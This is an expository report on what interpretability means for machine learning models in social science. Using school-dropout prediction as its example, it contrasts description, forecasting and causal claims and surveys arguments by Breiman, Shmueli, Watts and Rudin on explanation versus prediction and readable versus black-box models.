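# Interpretability of machine learning models in social science and what counts as an explanation

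## Explaining a model and explaining society

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model produces its outputs. Such a model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to recorded examples and then applies to new cases. Social scientists use these models to predict what will happen to people, classify texts and images, estimate effects and find hypotheses. They have to justify their conclusions to other scholars, and many turn to explanation methods from computer science. Those methods describe the model, but social scientists usually want to explain something outside it, such as why some pupils leave school early.

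*Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025) used one year of records on 1,721 students at a secondary school in urban Hong Kong. The researchers related changes in students' behaviour to dropout risk with a linear equation and reported that it explains "about 75.7% of the variance in dropout risk". In statistics, this means only that the equation's fitted values reproduce about three quarters of the variation in the recorded outcome. The researchers also named repeated absence and worsening schoolwork as the main factors that led one student to drop out, but the fit of an equation cannot establish why a person left school.

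A researcher who reports that absence "explains" dropout could mean that the model relies on absence, that absence and dropout tend to occur together, or that absence causes dropout.

A model's reliance on an input is a fact about the model, and a researcher can establish it without learning anything more about pupils. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Student Academic Performance Prediction* (2025), which concerns school performance rather than dropout, used SHAP, a method that credits each input with part of a prediction. It found that absence dominated the predictions for the 48 students in the test set. The model classified 30 of them correctly, but absence was still one of the five largest contributors among the students it got wrong. The SHAP values thus show what moved the model's output, whether or not the output was right.

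The association between absence and early leaving is a fact about pupils. Repeated absence is a strong predictor of early leaving, according to the OECD, and *Reconciling Contemporary Approaches to School Attendance and School Absenteeism*, a review of attendance research, describes a model of 165,715 Korean students in which unauthorised absence was among the main predictors. Such an association may be all that a school needs to draw up a list of pupils to watch, but it does not show what produces the pattern. The OECD's *Every Day Counts* traces absence to pressures from families, peers, schools and policy that interact over time, and any of these could also push a pupil out of school by another route.

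Wisconsin's dropout predictions show how much an explanation can depend on which associations a model contains. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored middle school pupils on more than 40 pieces of information, including absences (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sorted pupils well, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, against 70% of the high-risk group. But the researchers could predict dropout almost as well from the characteristics of schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and local poverty. Someone explaining the school-level model would report budgets and district demographics, while someone explaining the individual model might report absences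 for the same pupils.

The causal reading is the most demanding, because it means that the same pupil would have been more likely to graduate if she had missed fewer days. Economists have tried to estimate this effect directly. Liu, Lee and Gershenson (2021), in *The Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Secondary School Absences*, estimated that ten ninth-grade absences lower the probability of on-time graduation by 2%. Yaow, Gershenson and colleagues (2026), in *The Causal Effect of Student Absences Post Pandemic*, found that ten tenth-grade absences in Maryland lowered graduation by 3 percentage points after the pandemic, an effect about 40% smaller than before it. They also calculated that hidden differences between pupils who miss school and those who attend were unlikely to account for the result.

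These effects should be of a different order from the 27-point gap between Wisconsin's risk groups, and they are, because the gap reflects every difference between the two groups of pupils, while the Maryland estimate isolates the effect of missing ten days. A ranking of the inputs that matter most to a dropout model gives neither the gap nor the effect. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) reports the same criticism from within education research, that such rankings do not identify where an intervention would work. An accurate score also does not guarantee that acting on it helps. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of a risk threshold and estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%.

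### How a predictive model works

Researchers build a dropout model from records of pupils whose outcomes they already know. Each input variable, such as days absent or a test score, is called a feature. During training, the computer adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as the method allows. A flexible model can match them by memorising quirks of those pupils, so researchers set aside some records, called held-out data, and use them only for testing.

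Predicting a category (leaves school or stays) is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression. Social scientists also use "regression" for equations that relate an outcome to several variables, whatever their purpose, which causes some confusion. The statistician Leo Breiman described one project of each kind from the 1970s. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, Breiman tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, training on five years of data and testing on two. The model raised too many false alarms and the project failed. In the other project, Breiman trained a model on 25,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound contained chlorine. Tested on 5,000 compounds, it was right about 95% of the time.

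When they have fewer cases, researchers often rotate the held-out portion of the data. *Machine learning predicts upper secondary education dropout* (2024) divided its Finnish records into six parts and tested on each in turn, a procedure called cross-validation. Using information up to grade 6, its best classifier correctly identified 59% of the students who later dropped out and 59% of those who did not. Random guessing would average 50% across the two groups. The study also lists the features that most influenced this classifier's predictions, but those predictions were only modestly better than chance.

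In this report, a readable model is one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output, such as a short list of rules or an equation with five terms. The technical term is "inherently interpretable." A black box is a model that people cannot follow in this way, such as a large neural network. A model's type alone does not determine whether it is readable. Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an equation with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

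A readable model can still misrepresent the world. In Lipton's example of an equation relating vaccination to flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the equation also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The coefficient is easy to read, but someone who takes it for the effect of the vaccine can be misled.

Researchers usually rely on post-hoc explanation for a black box, which means they train the model first and then apply a separate method to describe its behaviour. A local explanation covers one case, such as why the model gave a particular pupil a high risk score. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across all the pupils it scores. Social scientists mostly ask about populations, so they tend to want global explanations, while the pupil's teacher may only care about the local one.

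### Technical definitions of interpretability

Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of interpretability. Lipton argued that the word covers several motives that have little in common. Some people want to trust a model, which might mean believing that it is accurate or merely feeling at ease with it. Others want to find causes, or to know whether a model will still work when conditions change. Still others want useful information for a human decision-maker, or assurance that decisions are fair. Standard training rewards a model for low error on data like those it has seen, but in each case the user wants something that this error does not measure. A method that serves one of these motives may not serve another.

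*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. It proposes testing explanations by what people can do with them, for example by giving people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output. The paper counts scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting interpretability. Nobody can write a complete formula for knowledge and train a model to maximise it, so scientists ask for explanations that people can convert into knowledge. The definition leaves that conversion to the scientist. A person may understand an explanation well enough to predict the model's every output, but Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a feasible explanation may not correspond to any causal structure.

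The account closest to the concerns of social science is *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). It defines interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model", where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The article's preprint, *Interpretable machine learning*, mentioned only relationships contained in data. The addition matters because a model may learn a relationship that the data do not support, or miss one that they do. The published definition covers both relationships in the data and relationships learned by the model, but it does not specify which of these a given explanation describes.

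Murdoch and colleagues do, however, distinguish two sources of error. The model may approximate the relationships in the data badly, or the explanation may misdescribe what the model learned. They call the first low predictive accuracy and the second low descriptive accuracy. This report calls them failures of reliability and faithfulness, respectively. Murdoch and colleagues advise researchers to aim for both kinds of accuracy and to check doubtful interpretations against outside evidence, such as a further experiment.

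Even with a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it, a researcher may be wrong about the phenomenon under study. Lipton retells a well-known medical case in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An explanation stating that asthma lowers the predicted risk would describe the model correctly, and the pattern was presumably in the records too, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be making a dangerous mistake. Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretability methods cannot verify whether a relationship is causal, because the methods were not designed to tell causal relationships from non-causal ones.

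The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that researchers use "interpretable" both for models that a person can take in all at once and for models whose parts a person can deliberately manipulate. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) highlights an argument that machine learning and the "explanation sciences", which include social science, expect different things from an explanation.

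### Explanation and prediction in social science

Social scientists also disagree about what counts as an explanation. For many quantitative researchers, explaining dropout means estimating a causal effect, such as how much graduation would change if absence changed. Others want a mechanism, the chain of steps by which missed lessons might lead to failed courses, then to missing credits and finally to leaving school. In the interpretive tradition associated with Max Weber, an explanation recovers people's reasons for acting, so a pupil who stays away to earn money and one who stays away to avoid a bully need different explanations even if their attendance records are identical. Some hold that a theory explains an outcome when it successfully predicts it, a view with respected precedents in the philosophy of science. The next section covers the dispute over which of these standards should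 apply to a given study.

Breiman's (2001) *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* has shaped how researchers contrast explanation with prediction. In Breiman's account, members of the data modelling culture assume that a specified random process generated the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this had harmed the field.

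Breiman complained that statisticians mistook their models for the world. When they fit a model and draw conclusions from it, he wrote, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." One of his examples was a study that regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. Gender was statistically significant, and readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. The model was perfectly readable, but Breiman doubted that the data could answer the question at all.

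Breiman's remedy was to judge models by their predictive accuracy. He argued that the closer a model's output is to nature's for the same case, the better the model emulates nature, so an accurate algorithm should yield more trustworthy information than a poorly fitting equation. This is a persuasive reason to distrust models that predict badly, but a weaker reason to trust the inner workings of those that predict well, since two procedures can produce the same outputs in different ways. Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It can learn to call anything orange a basketball and still do very well on held-out pictures from the same collection.

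Later statisticians have also treated the division as less sharp. A commentary titled *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* says the boundary between the two cultures is now very blurry. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* (2021) endorses Breiman's case for open-ended predictive methods but objects to his dismissal of Bayesian statistics, which does not require believing that the fitted model is true.

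*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) contrasts modelling purposes rather than modelling cultures. Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new observations. A third kind, descriptive modelling, summarises patterns in data without either aim. Shmueli deliberately limits explaining to causal explanation, reflecting the practice Shmueli saw in social science, where researchers mostly fitted equations that capture association to observational data and relied on their theory for the causal interpretation.

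Explanatory and predictive work differ because theories are about concepts, which data measure only indirectly. Suppose a theory holds that disengagement from school causes dropout, but the researcher has data only on days absent and perhaps some survey answers. In explanatory work, the researcher wants to test the theoretical relationship, so the fitted function should match it as closely as possible. In predictive work, the researcher can use any function of the measurements that forecasts well, whether or not it matches the theory.

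Shmueli makes the point precisely with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error of a prediction for a new case:

expected prediction error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the variation that would remain even with the correct model, perfectly estimated. Bias measures how far the model is, on average, from the true relationship. Var(f̂) measures how much the fitted model would change from one sample of pupils to another. A researcher testing a theory wants above all to keep bias low, while one making predictions wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger fall in variance. Suppose illness in the family contributes to dropout, but few records mention it, so any estimate of its effect is very noisy. Leaving it out makes the model wrong but may well improve its predictions. A researcher who then reads the model's features as a list of causes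 will find illness missing because its effect was hard to estimate, even though it contributes to dropout.

Prediction can still help someone who wants to explain. Shmueli argues that a good predictive model can reveal patterns that no theory anticipated and provide a benchmark for theories. A theory of dropout is probably missing something if a model based on it predicts far worse than the best algorithm, while further work on the model may gain little if it predicts nearly as well. Shmueli uses information systems as an example of a field where few researchers had built predictive models. A search of 1,072 papers published in its two top-rated journals between 1990 and 2006 found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those had properly built or tested a predictive model.

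## Deciding what kind of claim the model must support

Shmueli sorted models by purpose. A model's purpose also determines how well people need to understand it, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is interpretable enough before deciding what to claim. A school that only wants a list of pupils likely to leave can use a black box if its forecasts are accurate for new pupils. A researcher who wants to say why those pupils leave needs evidence that the model may not contain.

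### Causal effects and predicted outcomes

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts, Athey and colleagues, 2021) classifies studies by how far they aim to identify and estimate causal effects, and by how much they emphasize testing predictions of outcomes. Together, these two dimensions give the four cells below, each filled with an invented study of dropout.

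| | Little attention to predicting outcomes | Close attention to predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Little attention to causal effects | Descriptive modelling: a researcher reports one state's dropout rates for pupils with few, some and many absences. | Predictive modelling: a researcher trains a model on pupils who entered ninth grade from 2018 to 2020 and tests its forecasts on those who entered in 2021. |
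| Close attention to causal effects | Explanatory modelling: a researcher picks 50 of 100 schools at random to text parents about every absence, then compares dropout in the two sets of schools. | Integrative modelling: a researcher uses the results from those 100 schools to predict dropout in 20 others that are about to start texting, then checks the predictions. |

The descriptive study may need no model, since the researcher only has to count. The predictive study succeeds if the forecasts for the 2021 entrants are good, whether or not anyone knows how the model reached them. In the texting experiment, choosing schools at random makes the comparison fair, and the analysis may be as simple as subtracting one dropout rate from another. The researcher could find a real effect and still be unable to predict which pupils will leave, because one cause among many may account for very little of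 the variation in dropout.

Forecasts like those in the predictive study hold only while conditions stay roughly the same. If the state starts fining parents for absences, the pupils who still miss school may differ from those who missed it before, and the model's accuracy on past cohorts becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. In the integrative study, the researcher addresses this problem by predicting what will happen after a change. Hofman, Watts and colleagues urge computational social scientists to do more work of this kind. *Integrating Computer Prediction Methods in Social Science* (2022), a comment on their article, cautions that computer scientists developed these prediction methods with goals and ideas about knowledge that differ from those of social science.

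When a policy has never been tried, researchers cannot compare a model's predictions with the policy's actual effects. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), a paper about simulated societies, argues that prediction is not enough in such cases, and that researchers need a plausible account of the process to judge whether the model's output is acceptable. Where people have observed the relevant outcomes, or could observe them, comparing the output with those outcomes may suffice.

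### Stating the estimand

A cell in the schema is still a coarse description of a claim. "Absence matters for dropout" could belong in any of the four. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask every quantitative researcher to state an estimand, the exact quantity that the study aims to estimate in a specified population. Researchers must define it without referring to a statistical model. "The coefficient on absence in my regression" breaks this rule because its meaning changes whenever the researcher adds a variable.

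Their procedure starts with a theoretical estimand, which specifies a quantity defined for each person and the population over which to average it. The quantity may involve something nobody can observe, such as whether a pupil would have graduated had she missed fewer days. The researcher then names an empirical estimand, which involves only observable data, and defends the assumptions that connect the two. The researcher chooses an estimation method only after these steps. Machine learning usually enters at this last step, and a black box can be a reasonable choice there because the target no longer depends on the model.

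Suppose a researcher asks how ninth-grade absence relates to dropout among the N pupils who entered ninth grade in one state in 2021. Let Aᵢ equal 1 if pupil i missed 20 days or more and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ equal 1 if the pupil left without graduating. The descriptive estimand is a difference between two shares:

(average of Yᵢ among pupils with Aᵢ = 1) − (average of Yᵢ among pupils with Aᵢ = 0)

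With complete records, the researcher can simply calculate it.

The predictive version concerns pupils whose outcomes nobody knows yet, such as those who entered in 2025. For a pupil whose record of absences, test scores and so on is x, the estimand is the risk of leaving:

r(x) = Pr(Yⱼ = 1 | Xⱼ = x), for pupils j who entered in 2025

A model's output f̂(x) is an estimate of this risk. The researcher can observe whether a pupil leaves but not the risk itself, so she judges the model by its errors, for instance by the average of (Yⱼ − f̂(Xⱼ))² once the outcomes are known. This average depends on the model only through its outputs, so two models that work differently inside but give the same outputs get the same score.

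For the causal version, let Yᵢ(1) be what would happen to pupil i after missing 20 days or more, and Yᵢ(0) what would happen after missing fewer. The estimand is the average difference between them:

(1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Each pupil experiences only one of the two, so half of the quantities in this formula are missing from any set of records, however large. Researchers have to make up for the missing quantities with an experiment or with assumptions about which pupils are comparable.

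An invented example shows how much the descriptive and causal answers can differ. Of 1,000 pupils, 500 care for a sick relative. Among these carers, 400 miss 20 or more days of school, and 30% of them drop out, compared with 25% of the 100 who miss fewer. Among the other 500 pupils, 100 miss 20 or more days, and 10% of them drop out, compared with 5% of the 400 who miss fewer. Assume that caring is the only other relevant difference between pupils with many absences and those with few. In total, 130 of the 500 pupils with many absences drop out (26%), as do 45 of the 500 with few (9%). The descriptive estimand is the difference between these rates, 17 percentage points, while the causal estimand is the difference within each group, 5 points.

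Someone forecasting from absences alone would be right to assign risks of 26% and 9%. But a state that expected to prevent 85 dropouts (17% of 500) by ending long absences would prevent only 25. The rule "20 days or more means a 26% risk" is accurate and easy to read, but it would still mislead the state. Writing down the causal estimand also shows that the question doesn't specify how pupils would come to miss fewer days. Free bus passes and fines for parents might reduce absences equally but affect dropout differently.

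Social scientists more often begin with a hypothesis, such as "absence raises dropout". Brüderl and Auspurg (2022), in *From Hypotheses to Estimands?*, asked a sociology seminar whether the discipline should start with estimands instead. It can probably use both. A hypothesis of this kind predicts a direction without specifying the population or the quantity. A researcher can specify those in an estimand and then hypothesise about its sign.

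### Plausible reasons and tested predictions

An estimand specifies what to estimate, but sociologists also disagree about what makes an explanation good. In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2014) argued that his colleagues say an explanation should be causal, showing what would have happened had things been different, but tend to accept one once it makes behaviour understandable in terms of people's intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities. For example, when data show that some teachers alter their pupils' test answers, a social scientist imagines being a badly paid teacher who is unlikely to get caught. The cheating then makes sense, and the social scientist treats the imagined reasons as its causes.

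Watts thought this kind of imagining works well enough in daily life, where people know each other and quickly find out when they are wrong. It is much less reliable for the distant or large-scale events that sociologists study. People fill in some details of an imagined situation without noticing and leave out others that turn out to matter. In one experiment Watts cites, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music. Later events can also change what counts as the outcome, as when a missed promotion leads to a better career.

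Collective behaviour is also hard to explain because almost identical groups can behave very differently. Watts illustrates this with Mark Granovetter's model of a riot, in which each person joins once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot stops at one person. An observer who blamed the large riot on the crowd's anger would be giving a sensible but wrong explanation.

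Watts proposed testing explanations by prediction. A researcher builds an explanation from some cases, then checks whether it predicts another case of the same class that was not used to build it. The prediction can be a probability, and it can concern a past event or a pattern across many cases. For example, an explanation of why one girl left school would have to imply something about other pupils in her position. Watts considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient for a causal explanation, and he expected the explanations that pass to be less satisfying than the ones sociologists are used to.

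His example was a study of college graduates by Brand and Xie, who reported that the people least likely to attend college gain the most from it. They tested this on two sets of survey data. The pattern was strong for men in the national data and for women in the Wisconsin data, and close to zero for the other two groups. With only one data set, they could have given a simpler account.

Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, defended the interpretive tradition and the kind of understanding that Weber called *Verstehen*. They agreed that an understandable explanation may be false, but objected that Watts had shown only that understanding is insufficient, which leaves open whether it helps. Models that ignore people's reasons can also overfit, which means memorising the quirks of the cases at hand. Overfitting may be a greater threat to these models, because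 a reader who can't see why anyone would behave as a model implies can judge it only by the results its makers report.

Their best evidence comes from experiments on "minimal groups". Psychologists had found that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as admirers of the painter Klee and admirers of Kandinsky. This looked like an automatic bias, but Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues explained it by the participants' situation. Group membership was almost the only thing that everyone in the experiment knew about everyone else, so a participant could reasonably expect members of the same group to cooperate with each other and worry about losing a reputation within the group. Yamagishi and colleagues predicted that the bias would disappear if people knew their own group but membership was not common knowledge, and found that it did.

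Turco and Zuckerman made a similar case for ethnography, in which a researcher lives among the people under study. Harel Shapira joined the Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the border between the United States and Mexico. The volunteers talked about immigration and terrorism but rarely spotted anyone crossing. Most were veterans, and Shapira concluded that the patrols let them live like soldiers again. Turco and Zuckerman used this conclusion to predict that movements trying to recruit veterans will do better if their activities resemble military life.

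Turco and Zuckerman also criticised MusicLab, an experiment Watts had helped to run, in which anonymous participants listened to songs by unknown bands. When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, popularity became more concentrated, and different songs won in different groups. Early leads kept growing, whereas real hits go out of fashion. They attributed the difference to anonymity, since anonymous people have no reason to drop a song because everyone else likes it.

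Watts replied that his wording had invited a misunderstanding. He objected to using plausibility to evaluate explanations, not to using people's reasons to generate them, which he said was how his own network models began. Between two explanations that had passed the same causal test and predicted equally well, he would prefer the more interpretable one. But in practice, he argued, interpretable explanations are accepted without being tested in this way.

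Watts illustrated this with the success of the Beatles. He imagined colleagues training a model on data about every band ever formed. The model might account for 30 to 40% of the variation in album sales, and the most predictive feature might be having a single star. The Beatles had no single star, so the model would not explain their success. A cultural historian would instead point to the Liverpool music scene, newly affluent teenagers and the American mood after President Kennedy's assassination. Watts conceded that this account is far more satisfying, but denied that it could be causal, because nobody can observe the 1960s with one of these factors missing.

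Watts also found a mistake in one of his critics' own attempts at understanding. Turco and Zuckerman had reasoned that contributing to a public good never becomes less attractive as more people join in, while a fashion can become too popular. Watts cited a mathematical analysis he had published with Dunia Lopez-Pintado, which showed that either pattern can arise in either setting, depending on details such as how contributions turn into benefits. Data are therefore needed to determine which pattern holds in a given case.

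The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Yamagishi arrived at his theory by thinking about what participants wanted, and an experiment gave it credibility. The criticism of MusicLab also amounts to a prediction that hits would fade if participants could see who liked what. Turco and Zuckerman's cases support their view that attention to reasons leads researchers to good hypotheses, and the cases pass the kind of test that Watts demands. The two sides still dispute whether the best-tested explanations will usually also be the most satisfying, and both offer only examples as evidence.

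Researchers who use machine learning can make the same mistake when they read a list of important features. If absence and failing grades top the list, teachers will find it convincing, but they would have found those features convincing without the model. In the slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts distinguishes two reasons for wanting interpretability. Some people value it for its own sake, which is a preference and cannot be wrong. Others treat it as a sign that an explanation is causal or will hold in new cases. Watts calls this wrong in principle and often in practice, and recommends testing for those properties directly.

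### Accurate but opaque models of people

In *Don't "research fast and break things"*, David Leslie (2022), an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, criticises computational social scientists who abandon explanation and understanding as aims and use methods that optimise only predictive accuracy. As models combine more features in more complex ways, the effect of changing one input comes to depend so heavily on the others that people can no longer follow the reasons for an output.

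Part of the objection concerns how social data are produced. Social media posts include those from automated accounts and impersonators, and the platform's algorithms influence what everyone sees and writes. Leslie warns that researchers who overlook this will build the distortions into their models. As with Lipton's orange basketballs, testing on held-out data from the same source offers little protection. A dropout model could have the same problem if some schools record absences carefully and others do not. A readable model would reproduce the same error, but a person reading it might notice.

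Leslie also raises moral concerns. Researchers who see people only as elements in an automated analysis may neglect their privacy, autonomy and consent. Social research can also change what it studies when companies and governments build its measures and theories into systems that steer behaviour. Making a model more accurate does not remove these concerns. A pupil with a high risk score may be owed a reason for it even if the score is well founded, so a forecast that needs no explanation for scientific purposes may need one when a school acts on it.

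As an argument about knowledge, the objection is strongest against researchers who treat accuracy as the whole of science, and Watts is not one of them. Philosophers also disagree about how much opacity matters. Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's complexity or black-box nature is not what limits understanding.

Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, had already rejected the choice between accuracy and interpretability, describing the two as complements in evaluating explanations. They conceded that the most accurate models are often complex and that pursuing accuracy unthinkingly can produce spurious claims. But they noted that simple models do not always generalise better than complex ones, and that researchers may be able to find the most accurate model first and then look for a simpler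 one that predicts almost as well. They also wrote that "understanding" can mean either feeling that something makes sense or successfully accounting for observed regularities. People can have one without the other, and Hofman, Sharma and Watts saw no scientific basis for preferring either.

This is convincing as advice about what to look for in an explanation, but a single model may not provide both. Researchers must measure in each case how much accuracy they lose by using a simpler version.

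A model's reported accuracy also depends on which cases researchers include and how they measure success. Hofman, Sharma and Watts took all Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most visited websites, and used each poster's past success to predict how widely the post would spread. With the same data and model, one researcher could use only some of the posts, measure how well the model ranks successes above failures, and call the predictions "extremely accurate". Another could use all the posts, measure how closely the model predicts how widely each one spreads, and report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.

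A prediction task can also stop matching the research question. Some researchers watch a post spread for a while before they predict its final reach. Their forecasts are much better, but the question has changed from what makes a post succeed to which posts will keep spreading. Similarly, a dropout model that includes the weeks just before pupils leave may be excellent at identifying who is about to leave but give little insight into why.

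A poor prediction does not always count against an explanation. Hofman, Sharma and Watts imagine one world in which success depends almost entirely on skill and another in which it depends almost entirely on luck. In the world of luck, even a perfect model would do little better than predicting the average for everyone. An explanation that accounts for a small share of the variation might therefore be incomplete, or it might account for all the variation that can be explained. For most social outcomes, nobody knows how much that is. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) describes a contest in which 160 teams predicted children's life outcomes and barely beat a simple baseline. This uncertainty makes Watts's test harder to apply than his three steps suggest, because a researcher whose explanation predicts badly cannot be sure whether the explanation is flawed or the outcome is inherently hard to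 predict.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The argument over social prediction has continued into 2026. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, argues that machine learning, including the generative kind, produces patterns of association even when researchers present them in causal language. When a model predicts incarceration rates from neighbourhood characteristics, he writes, "The model describes a regularity; the interpretation imputes a force." *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for the opposing camp, is more hopeful about a quantitative science of society, but also asks researchers to state whether they are claiming a description, a forecast, a causal effect or a mechanism.

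Social scientists also use models to measure concepts in texts and images and to find new hypotheses. These uses fit less neatly into the four cells, but the table covers them too.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Must people understand the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | These pupils will probably leave early. | Low error on later cohorts or other schools, compared with a simple baseline | Not to show that it is accurate. Understanding helps people anticipate when changed conditions will break it, and pupils may be owed reasons if a school acts on it. |
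| Measurement | These essays express disengagement from school. | Agreement with careful human coding, and a check that errors do not differ between the groups under comparison | Usually not, but researchers must know what errors it makes and for whom. |
| Association | Pupils who miss more days leave more often. | A stated population, data that represent it, and an estimate with its uncertainty | Only if researchers read the association off the model instead of calculating it from the data. |
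| Cause | Fewer absences would reduce dropout. | Random assignment, or defensible assumptions that make pupils comparable | Not necessarily. People must understand the research design, and no amount of insight into the model replaces it. |
| Mechanism | Missed lessons lead to failed courses, and failed courses lead pupils to leave. | Evidence for each step, and predictions on which rival mechanisms disagree | Yes, if researchers present the model as a picture of the mechanism. |
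| New hypothesis | Pupils whose friends change schools are more likely to leave. | A test on data that played no part in finding the hypothesis | Enough for someone to state the pattern in words that others can test. |

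## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

Several of the claims in this table can rest on either kind of model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate than a black box, though many researchers believe it. Whether a readable model can be as accurate in a given case depends on the data and on how well the researcher builds it.

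### How people read simple models

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum. For a pupil with features x₁ to x_K, the output is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K

Each coefficient is the difference in the model's output between two pupils who differ by one unit on the coefficient's feature and match on all the others. If x₁ is days absent and b₁ is 0.01, ten more days absent add 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of dropout, whether the pupil goes from 0 days to 10 or from 40 to 50.

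An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

ŷ = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

The researcher plots one curve per feature. The curve for absence might stay flat for the first five days, climb steeply until 30 days and then level off. A reader can find a pupil's score by taking the height of each curve at the pupil's value for that feature and adding the heights to b₀.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A short tree for predicting dropout might first split pupils by whether they failed a course, then split only those who failed by whether they missed more than 20 days. A reader follows one path to its end, such as "failed a course, missed more than 20 days, 35% risk". Because the conditions on a path apply together, this tree can show that absence matters only for pupils who failed a course, which the two formulas above cannot show.

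Lipton notes that long equations and deep decision trees stop being readable. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, and adds that older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate.

Correlated features can defeat a reader even when the equation is short. Suppose the records contain both days absent and lessons missed, and every school day has five lessons. These three formulas then give every pupil the same score:

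- 0.01 × days
- 0.002 × lessons
- −0.01 × days + 0.004 × lessons

In the last one, absence looks protective. Real features rarely match each other this exactly, but the closer they come, the harder it is to tell from the data how much to attribute to each.

Interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, cause a different problem. Suppose each absence adds one point to a pupil's risk if the pupil is failing and nothing otherwise. If the two groups are the same size and have similar absences, an additive model will estimate half a point for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. A tree handles interactions better, but a small change in the training data may produce a very different tree. Rudin sees this instability as an advantage because an expert can pick the most sensible of several equally accurate trees. That suits someone designing a decision tool, but a scholar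 can conclude little from which question comes first in the tree if another sample would have changed it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin writes about high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical care. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest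 for everybody else.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The researcher chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

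Rudin reports the same pattern in credit scoring. In a 2018 contest, FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. The black boxes were no more accurate than readable models, and an additive model from Rudin's own group won a prize. In another project, she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. Changing the algorithm altered performance by 1% at most. Reading the models helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

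Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models. A finite data set usually permits many models that predict almost equally well, which she calls a Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. She presents this as a theory, and it does not guarantee that researchers will find such a model.

She also criticizes post-hoc explanations. An explanation that reproduced the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, users cannot tell which one.

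An explanation may also reproduce a model's outputs while naming features the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

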